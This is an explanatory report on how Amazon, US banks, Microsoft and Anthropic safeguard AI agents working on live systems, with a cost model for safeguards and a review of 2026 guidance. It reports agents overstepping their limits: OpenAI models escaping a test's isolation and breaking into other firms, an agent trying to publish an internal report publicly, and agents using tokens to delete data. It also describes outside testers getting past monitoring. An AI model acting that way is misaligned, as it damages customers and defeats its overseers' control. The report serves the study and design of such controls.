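Amazon, several US banks, Microsoft and Anthropic all let AI agents work on systems they depend on, but each relies mainly on a different safeguard. Amazon has people review changes, and the banks restrict what agents can access. Microsoft lets its agent investigate freely but recommends approval for repairs in production, while Anthropic has a second model check its agents' actions.

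| | Amazon | US banks | Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Anthropic's own coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What agents may reach | What the engineer's account and the tool's settings allow | A shorter list of systems and activities than before | What the customer's permissions allow | Includes shared computing clusters |
| Who approves | A colleague, reportedly two for critical retail systems | Not specified | An administrator, or nobody in autonomous mode | A second model, then the user after repeated blocks |
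| What is logged | Reportedly, a written record of each change | Systems reached, actions and approvals | Tool calls, commands and approval decisions | Activity that separate monitoring systems examine |
| How agents are stopped | Not specified | Time limits, with kill switches under review | A stop setting | Blocked actions, then a pause |
| Main cost | Reviewers' time and slower releases | Backup processes for when an agent is off | An hourly charge plus usage | Extra computation for each check |

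### Amazon's extra reviews

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One lasted six hours and left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Ars Technica (2026) reports in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* that a briefing note for the following week's operations meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that somebody had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

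Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have.

It is hard to see how the cause was unrelated to AI if the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. If she had read the wiki herself, she might have made the same mistake, but she might also have noticed that the page was old, which a confident summary can hide. Amazon is probably right that its systems should have limited the damage whoever made the error. The incident also shows that an agent can cause an outage without access to production if someone with access trusts its description of the system.

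There are three accounts of the rules that followed:

- **Senior sign-off:** the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, describes this as one of the guardrails that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned to introduce at the meeting.
- **Two reviews:** NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them.
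- **No new rule for AI:** Amazon says it is false that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off.

The first and third accounts conflict, unless Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon then dropped it. The second and third could both be true, because a rule that requires two reviews for every change to 335 systems isn't specific to AI. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes, because a company knows which system a change affects but has to rely on the engineer to say whether an AI tool helped.

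Amazon announced mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro outage in December. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If it covers only people, an agent running under an engineer's account could still act without a second person seeing the command.

The size of the damage is also unclear. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the outages disrupted customer orders, but Amazon's statement does not confirm how many orders were lost and says only that the outages varied in impact and duration. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector during one outage, but that figure can't be converted into lost orders because it counts only people who chose to report a problem.

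### Banks restrict access first

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolation of a security test and broke into systems at other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Several large and mid-sized US banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, Hindustan Times reported in November. These banks tightened their controls without having had such an accident themselves.

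Unnamed banking and industry sources described the banks' controls. Four described limits on what internal agents can access. Two said that banks were narrowing agents' credentials and separating test environments from daily operations. Only one mentioned limits on how long an agent can keep working. Some of the controls already existed, and the banks have since tested or extended them. It is therefore unclear how much is new, or how many banks use any particular control.

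Most of these measures would also help against honest mistakes. A time limit, for instance, stops an agent that has been making errors for hours. The banks also keep activity records out of agents' reach, mainly so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did, but this would stop an agent from deleting old logs to free disk space too.

According to one source, those records need to show which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. The banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's credential. That check works only once every agent has its own identity.

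Four sources said that banks are reviewing kill switches, which disconnect a malfunctioning agent from other systems and identify any processes it has started. Identifying those processes matters because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop its work. For example, an employee might disconnect an agent when a job it launched has updated 2,000 of 5,000 loan records. The job may continue, or it may stop and leave the records inconsistent. Somebody has to find the job and decide whether to finish it or undo it.

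A kill switch is also useless if nobody dares to use it. If a bank switches off an agent that screens payments for fraud, payments could go through unscreened or not go through at all. According to one source, banks are therefore testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. These backups are probably the most expensive part of the arrangement, since a bank has to maintain a second way of doing work it has already automated, but the sources gave no figures.

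### Microsoft separates diagnosis from repair

Microsoft uses its Azure SRE Agent on its own services and sells it to customers of Azure, its cloud business. The agent investigates incidents using logs, measurements, source code and recent changes. It can run read commands without approval. Microsoft offers two modes for repairs. In review mode, the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Microsoft's sample request, the agent proposes restarting a slow web application and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. In autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and then reports it.

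Some defaults are less cautious than Microsoft's advice. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, and a new agent starts in that mode. But its documentation lists autonomous mode as the default for scheduled tasks and for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular kinds of incident. A customer who sets up a response plan for production therefore has to check that it is set to review mode.

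Even in review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds other controls, it can send emails, post messages and query outside systems without approval, even though a mistaken email to customers is harder to undo than a restart.

Permissions provide a second barrier. An agent whose own identity has read-only access can't carry out a repair, even in autonomous mode. Microsoft explains that the agent has to ask an administrator to authorise the action. Customers can therefore use read-only access to prevent a wrongly chosen mode from leading to an unapproved change, but repairs then have to wait for an administrator.

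Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the patterns the team consistently approves. That is a short trial for anything uncommon. A restart that comes up once a day would produce 28 approvals in four weeks. Even if all 28 restarts worked, the team could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 10%.

Microsoft logs every tool call with its input and output, every command the agent runs on Azure, and every decision to approve or reject a proposal. For each incident, the log shows which mode the agent was in and whether it resolved the problem or only helped. In November 2026, Microsoft announced that the agent would get its own identity in the company's login system and could investigate systems on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Those clouds' audit logs can record what the agent does there. Microsoft's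 *azure sre agent* notes that the session name in the Amazon logs identifies the agent but not the investigation. An engineer who wants to know why the agent looked at a database therefore has to match the times by hand.

An administrator can stop the agent by selecting "Stop" in its settings. The agent keeps its configuration, and Microsoft keeps charging a fixed fee until the customer deletes the agent. During the preview, that fee was 4 billing units an hour, or 2,880 over 30 days. Microsoft charges separately for the agent's work, and since April 2026 that charge has depended on how much text the model processes.

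### AI laboratories check their own agents

Anthropic uses auto mode, its automated checker, as the default for all its internal work with Claude Code. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

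The checker appears to provide much of the protection that narrow credentials provide at the banks. It stopped an internal agent's mass deletion, but Anthropic doesn't mention whether the agent's credential would have allowed the deletion. If it would have, only the checker protected other people's training jobs, and in Anthropic's own tests the checker missed some dangerous actions.

Anthropic also has systems that monitor its internal agents, and it has let outsiders test some of them. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week review in March 2026, in which one METR employee tried to get past part of the monitoring and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. After the July break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant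 infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both laboratories have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, in Anthropic's case as an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such reviews run continuously, cover agents' permissions as well as monitoring, and lead to detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would help outsiders judge how much a laboratory's agents can access, which is hard to tell from a few examples of blocked actions. However, the commitments don't restrict what the agents may do in the meantime.

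### Why the arrangements differ

Anthropic's coding agents mostly produce code, which an engineer can inspect before release and revert afterwards. A fast automated check therefore makes sense for much of their work, even if it occasionally misses an error. A bank can't easily recall a payment or undo a disclosure of customer records, so it has a stronger reason to keep agents away from critical systems altogether. Restarting a web server falls in between, because it may interrupt customers for a minute but usually destroys nothing, so Microsoft can reasonably offer to automate it.

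Amazon's engineers can often reverse a bad software change to its retail systems, but they can't recover the sales lost while the checkout was down. CNBC reported that Treadwell's remedy was "controlled friction" in changes to the most important parts of the site. This slows every change to those parts, including harmless ones, but improves the chance of catching a bad one before it reaches shoppers.

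Regulation probably explains part of the banks' approach, though their sources mainly cited the July break-in. Supervisors already have a legal right to examine banks on site, so banks need to be able to show who did what. Banks can also extend to agents the systems they use to manage employees' access, and one source said they are treating agents more like employees. Outside scrutiny of AI laboratories is newer. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year, but the laboratories host evaluators in their offices voluntarily.

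Staff capacity limits how much any of these organisations can rely on human review. If each of Amazon's 335 systems had ten changes a week and a second review took half an hour, the extra reviews would take 1,675 hours a week, the full-time work of about 42 engineers. Amazon cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so they may not have removed many reviewers, but they can't have made extra reviews easier to staff. The difficulty of staffing reviews may be one reason the reset was limited to 90 days.

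Microsoft reported in August 2026 that the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents. If people had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 125,000 hours, which is a year's work for more than 60 people. Review mode is practical only if most incidents need no repair, or if the routine repairs don't need approval.

Pressure to adopt agents works against caution. *We may be flying blind* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon employees had been running agents on pointless tasks to climb a leaderboard called KiroRank. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May, saying that it had been a trial that only some employees used and that the company discourages measuring productivity this way. Such a ranking conflicts with requiring extra review, because it rewards engineers for using agents more, while the review slows them down.

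Microsoft and Anthropic also sell the agents they use and present their own use to customers as evidence, so they have a reason to find arrangements that let agents do more. One source said the July break-in had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. But all the major US banks already use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, so they are restricting agents rather than giving them up.

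### Which arrangements have published results

Only Microsoft and Anthropic have published data on how their arrangements perform. Microsoft's figures come from announcements promoting the product, and they don't fit together well:

| Date | Engineering hours saved | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 20,000 | None given |
| March 2026 | Over 20,000 | Over 35,000 "mitigated" |
| April 2026 | Over 50,000 in nine months | Over 35,000 "handled autonomously" |
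| August 2026 | None given | Over 1.5 million processed, "up to 50%" resolved without a person |

The first figure comes from *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), and Microsoft repeated the same number of hours when it launched the product four months later. Within weeks, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) gave a much higher number. If half of the 1.5 million incidents in Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) were resolved without a person, the total would be about 21 times the April figure. The agent's use may have grown very quickly, or the later count may include minor alerts that the earlier one left out. "Up to 50%" could also describe the best service rather than the average.

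AbdulAziz reports an even larger improvement for one team, Azure App Service, where the average time to contain an incident fell from 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes. The two figures are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of incident. A 40-hour average also suggests that many of the older cases spent time waiting in a queue, in which case much of the gain came from starting work sooner. That still helps customers, but it is weak evidence of how good the agent's repairs are.

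Microsoft's figures don't show how often the agent made an incident worse. Anthropic's data are better in this respect, because it has published the share of dangerous actions that its checker missed in tests. For its internal use, though, it gives three examples of actions that the checker stopped and no count of those it missed. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, but customers choose the mode themselves, and those who already submit more changes may be more likely to choose it.

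For Amazon and the banks, the available evidence covers only their policies, and much of it comes from leaked documents and unnamed sources. The number of serious outages before, during and after Amazon's 90-day reset would help show whether its extra reviews work. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's two public statements to February and March 2026, too early to include those figures.

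Microsoft's customers are best placed to produce the missing numbers. Their logs already contain which incidents the agent resolved and whether it had approval. The fields Microsoft lists for each incident don't include whether a repair caused further damage, so an engineer would have to record that separately.

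## How much risk should an organisation accept, and who answers for it?

A company that lets an agent change a live system accepts some risk, because every check misses some dangerous actions and even good backups take time to restore. It can compare safeguards by estimating the average cost of one action:

*C* = *r* + *f*·*b* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

- *r* is the cost of checking the action.
- *f* is the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that the check stops.
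- *b* is the cost of one blocked harmless action, such as an engineer's time to release it.
- *p* is the chance that an action is damaging.
- *d* is the share of damaging actions that the check catches.
- *L* is the loss from a damaging action that gets through, after recovery.

Each safeguard improves some of these terms and usually makes others worse:

| Safeguard | What improves | What gets worse |
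|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials | *p* and *L* fall | The agent can do less work |
| Sandbox | *L* falls | The agent can do less work, and engineers have to maintain it |
| Dry run | *d* rises if somebody reads the result | *r* rises slightly |
| Human approval | *d* rises | *r* rises a lot, and *f*·*b* rises |
| Automated check | *d* rises | *r* rises slightly, and *f*·*b* rises |
| Backups and delayed deletion | *L* falls | The company pays for storage and restore tests |
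| More autonomy | *r* falls | *d* falls |

The formula leaves out the value of work that narrower access prevents, such as repairs an engineer must make because the agent has read-only access. Adding this lost value, averaged over all actions, as a term *w* gives *C* = *r* + *f*·*b* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *w*. Unlike *b*, which applies when a check wrongly stops something the agent is allowed to do, *w* covers work the company has not given the agent access to do.

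### An invented month

Suppose a retailer's agents make 1,000 changes a month, two of which are damaging, and each damaging change costs $50,000 if nobody can undo it. The dollar amounts and the number of damaging changes are invented. The detection rates come from the tests of human approval and of Anthropic's checker, with the rate for the more alert group of people rounded to 60%.

| Arrangement | Checking and recovery | Blocked harmless changes | Expected losses | Monthly total |
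|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Human review, 13.6% caught | $10,000 | $0 | $86,400 | $96,400 |
| Human review, 60% caught | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Automated check, 83% caught | $50 | $40 | $17,000 | $17,090 |
| Recovery only | $3,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Recovery and automated check | $3,050 | $40 | $680 | $3,770 |

Human review costs $10 a change, and the table favours it by assuming that reviewers never refuse a harmless change. The automated check wrongly blocks four changes, which costs $10 each. Recovery costs $3,000 a month and cuts each loss from $50,000 to $2,000. Recovery does better than any of the checks alone because it also reduces the loss from damaging changes that no reviewer or model would have detected.

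A check is worthwhile when its cost, *r* + *f*·*b*, is less than the losses it prevents, *p*·*d*·*L*. At $10 a change, human review is worthwhile only if a damaging change costs more than about $8,300 when reviewers catch 60% of damaging changes, or about $36,800 when they catch 13.6%. With recovery in place, the two damaging changes cost $4,000 in total, so reviewing every change would cost $10,000 to save at most $4,000. The retailer should reserve human review for changes that recovery can't undo, such as sending customer data to an outside company.

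The automated check looks worth its cost only at the error rates in Anthropic's own test. At the rates in the independent stress test (81.0% missed, 19.8% wrongly blocked), using the check alone would cost the retailer about $83,000 a month. Combining it with recovery would cost about $8,270. That is more than recovery alone, because the check would prevent only $760 of losses while its false blocks would cost $1,976. The retailer therefore needs to measure the check's error rates on its own tasks before relying on it.

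The recovery figure is also optimistic, because it assumes every restore works. If one restore in twenty fails and the retailer then loses the full $50,000, the average loss rises from $2,000 to $4,400, and recovery alone costs $11,800 a month.

Whether narrower access is worth its cost depends on what other safeguards are in place. Suppose that removing one permission prevents one of the two damaging changes, but engineers then have to make 100 changes a month by hand, at $40 each. The retailer would spend $4,000 to save $50,000 if it had no other safeguard, but only $2,000 if it had recovery in place. The smaller saving would be a reason to leave the permission alone, unless the permission also lets the agent delete the backups, as the token at PocketOS in effect did, because the loss would then be $50,000 again.

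### Where the average misleads

The average loss is a good guide when a company can absorb the loss many times over, but not when a single loss would bankrupt it, because it would have no later months in which to recover the money. Suppose a firm with $2 million in the bank has a 0.5% chance each month of a $5 million loss. The average loss is $25,000 a month, so by that measure a safeguard that costs $30,000 a month is too expensive. Without the safeguard, though, the firm has about a 16.5% chance of going bankrupt within three years.

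The owners would see even more reason to take the risk. If they can lose only the firm's $2 million, their average loss is $10,000 a month, and the other $3 million falls on customers and creditors. Those people have usually not agreed to the risk and may not know it exists. At PocketOS, nobody had asked the people who arrived to collect rental cars whether an agent should work near the booking database.

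A company can partly correct for this by including customers' losses in *L*. If a deletion costs the company $50,000 and its customers $150,000, then *L* is $200,000, and safeguards that looked too expensive may become worthwhile. But the company can still trade its customers' losses against its own savings. I think customers who can't refuse the risk should at least have a way to keep working during an outage, and compensation afterwards.

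Parnes (2026), a co-founder of a security company, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that official guidance on agent incidents leaves outside victims exposed because it isn't written for them. One of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but this still leaves victims dependent on the organisation whose agent harmed them.

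The formula also treats each action as a separate event, although mistakes often come in groups. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata points out that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little.

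Two damaging changes a month come to 24 a year. If all 24 happened in one afternoon, the yearly average would stay the same, but recovery would cost more and the $2,000 figure would no longer apply. An engineer who needs two hours to restore one system would need 48 hours to restore all 24, and the last customers would wait two days.

Finally, *p* is usually a guess. Even 300 changes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean ten damaging changes a month instead of two. A company can deal with this by trying several values:

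| Damaging changes a month | Automated check only | Recovery and automated check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1,790 | $3,158 |
| 2 | $17,090 | $3,770 |
| 20 | About $170,000 | About $9,900 |

If damaging changes are as rare as in the first row, the retailer wastes about $1,400 a month by paying for recovery. If they are as common as in the last row, it loses about $160,000 a month by not paying for it. The retailer can therefore decide to pay for recovery without knowing which row is right.

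### When to forbid an action

Forbidding an agent to do something usually means that a person does it instead, and people also make mistakes. Let *h* be the cost of having a person do the work and *q* the chance that the person causes the same damage. The agent is the cheaper choice only if

*r* + *f*·*b* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *h* + *qL*

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives

*p*(1 − *d*) < *q* + (*h* − *r* − *f*·*b*)/*L*

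The left side is the chance that the agent does damage that its check misses. The fraction on the right is the money saved by using the agent divided by the possible loss, so it shrinks towards zero as the possible loss grows. For very large losses, the company should therefore forbid the agent from taking the action unless the agent, with its check, is less likely to do damage than the person.

Suppose the retailer wants an agent to delete old tables from its production database. An engineer takes 15 minutes per deletion, which costs $25, and deletes the wrong table once in 10,000 times. The automated check on the agent costs 9 cents per deletion, including false blocks, and catches 83% of mistakes. If a wrong deletion costs $50,000, the agent is worth using only if it chooses the wrong table less than once in about 280 deletions. If a wrong deletion costs $5 million, the limit is once in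 about 1,600.

The retailer also needs evidence that the agent meets the limit. A run of *n* actions without a mistake puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, so the agent would need to make roughly 850 deletions without a mistake in the first case and 4,900 in the second. At ten deletions a month, that would take about seven and forty years respectively. The engineer can do the same ten deletions for $250 a month, so the retailer should forbid the agent to delete production tables.

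Drawing on the economics of organisations, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the cost of closely monitoring an agent on high-consequence tasks can make a human the cheaper choice. They also want stricter barriers to liability around irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or executing a trade, than around reversible ones.

If one wrong command could put a company out of business, the company should change the system so that no single command can do that much damage, for example by delaying deletions and keeping a copy of the data under a separate account. Forbidding agents to run the command is not enough, because an engineer could also run it by mistake.

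Some companies decide what to forbid without estimating *p* at all. In a case study in the Singapore framework, the software company Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores sorted the requests into three groups:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
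|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolve them alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security and permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos says that retiring its old ticketing system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study doesn't include error rates, so it can't show whether the lines between groups are in the right places. The method is cheap and doesn't require the number that companies are least likely to know, but it ignores how often mistakes happen. Thousands of mildly harmful mistakes in the first group could cost more than one bad deployment, and the audits would have to catch that.

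To enforce a prohibition, IMDA advises companies to remove the agent's access to the tool instead of relying on an instruction.

### A named owner and a recorded decision

IMDA calls the risk that remains after all safeguards "residual risk", and advises organisations to decide whether it is tolerable. A specific person has to make this decision. In another of the framework's case studies, PwC Singapore assigns each use of its report-drafting agents a "use case owner", who remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A separate risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system monitors it, and people must check a draft before using it.

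The person who owns the risk should have the authority to withdraw the agent's access and the budget to pay for safeguards. An engineer who approves commands at night usually has neither, so she is a poor choice. If the company has accepted that reviewers will miss some dangerous commands, it should not treat each miss as a reviewer's personal failure. If Amazon had named an owner, it could also have asked that person why the engineer in the Kiro outage had broader permissions than expected.

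An agent's credentials can help to trace responsibility. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for agents' identities. One is that an organisation should be able to trace every agent back to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. However, the person who launched the agent may not have had the authority to accept the risk.

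The company therefore needs a written record of the decision as well. At the retailer, it could read:

> The agent may restart one web server at a time while at least eight others are healthy, but it must not restart the login service. We expect up to one bad restart a month, which would interrupt some customers for about a minute. The head of operations accepts this risk until 1 March or until we change the model, whichever comes first.

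A record like this makes the estimate of bad restarts easy to check. If there are five in the first month, the estimate was wrong and the owner has to decide again. The expiry date stops the company from relying on a decision everybody has forgotten. Readers can also spot what the record leaves out. Someone from the warehouse, for example, might ask why it doesn't mention the scanners.

More senior people should decide whether to accept a risk when the possible loss is larger. A team leader can reasonably accept the risk of a minute's disruption, but only the board or chief executive should accept a risk that could close the company.

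### Dividing the blame, and the bill

Several companies usually contribute to an accident. One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the loss with the least effort or expense. In the PocketOS accident, the user, the tool maker (Cursor) and the infrastructure provider (Railway) could each have prevented the loss with little effort or expense.

A delay on deletions through Railway's API would have protected every customer at once, including those who had never thought about agents, which is a strong reason to expect providers to delay deletion by default. If Cursor had made its agent stop and ask after every failed credential, it would have interrupted other users more often. One party's ability to prevent the accident does not excuse the others. Even with these safeguards, PocketOS would have been responsible for where it kept its tokens, because it was the only party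 that knew which ones mattered.

Who pays is a separate question that depends on contracts and national law. IMDA advises companies to agree with their suppliers in advance on who is responsible for security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the company should reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance. Its framework also suggests asking suppliers for keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of what each agent did. If a supplier can't provide them, the company can choose another supplier or give the agent less to do.

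A contract can shift less of the loss than it appears to. Suppose a hosting company limits its liability to one year's fees, and a customer pays $100 a month. If the host is entirely at fault for a $50,000 loss, the customer can recover at most $1,200. The customer may also owe money to its own customers. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and one bad restart by an agent can use that up. Outages caused by an agent count toward that limit unless the contract makes an exception.

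Insurance is most useful for losses that could ruin an organisation, because the average loss doesn't reflect that risk. The firm with a 0.5% monthly chance of losing $5 million might pay $35,000 a month for a policy that covers everything above the first $100,000. It would then pay about $35,500 a month on average instead of $25,000, but a single accident could no longer put it out of business.

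That protection depends on the policy's wording, and ordinary business or cyber insurance may not cover accidents caused by an agent. A policy that pays only for break-ins might not cover a deletion by the company's own agent using a valid credential. An exclusion for losses caused by AI could remove the cover altogether, or lead to a dispute about whether the agent or the engineer caused the loss. Such a dispute could be hard to settle, as the one over Amazon's outage shows.

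Cover sold specifically for AI agents could close such gaps, but a buyer should check at least four points:

- Does the policy cover honest mistakes and overeager actions as well as attacks?
- Does it cover customers' losses, or only the company's own?
- Does it treat fifty wrong actions by copies of one agent as one claim or fifty? This affects both the deductible and the maximum payment.
- Does it lapse if the company changes the model or raises the agent's autonomy level?

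Public incident counts don't give a failure rate, so an insurer setting a price has as much trouble estimating the risk as the company does. A low premium is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. Insurance can compensate for lost money but can't restore a customer's deleted records.

### What official guidance requires

Most of the official guidance on agents published in 2026 is advice. The strictest is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released it on 1 May (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also want companies to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies,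 and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Read literally, this advice would rule out much of what companies already do, including letting agents repair production systems. But for riskier work, the same document recommends human approval where errors would have serious consequences, as with system resets and the deletion of critical records. It says the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide when to require approval. A company that already uses agents for more than low-risk tasks can still follow these recommendations, but it can't pass any losses on to the agencies, which disclaim responsibility for damage that results from relying on their guidance.

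Singapore takes a more permissive approach. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's January announcement, presents the framework as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It lets organisations decide which tasks to give agents, rather than limiting agents to low-risk tasks, and lists factors that affect how likely and how severe a mistake is, such as the agent's autonomy and how easily its actions can be reversed. Under the framework, organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

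The October guidance that Parnes criticises came from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but NIST says they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

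The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that breach the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The deletion at PocketOS would probably qualify, because the agent used a token it had no reason to touch. A mistake within the assigned task might not, even if it did as much damage. A company that records only control incidents would therefore underestimate *p*. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document also defines near-misses as events that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Recording these would help a company estimate *p* before it suffers a loss.

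Under the practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start or resume deployments only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. For a company with hundreds of small agents, this is practical only if leaders approve categories of use and leave individual cases to named owners.

A company's binding duties come from reporting laws, contracts and industry rules. It has to check which of these apply to it, because following all ten practices would not show that it had met them. The Vanguard USA notes that the document distinguishes legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA where required, from sharing details of control incidents with NIST, which is voluntary.

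The law firm Pillsbury observes that NIST's frameworks, though voluntary, often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers require. A bank that ignores them might have to explain why to its examiner, and a small software company might find that a customer's contract requires them. A company that decides not to follow a recommendation should give the reason in its record of the decision.

The guidance is also likely to change. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards can't yet fully meet all ten of its identity principles, and it has not yet published its detailed practice guide. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needs to develop. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, and a risk management framework for agents tenth. Co-author Everett Smith co-founded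 a company that could profit from such frameworks. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.
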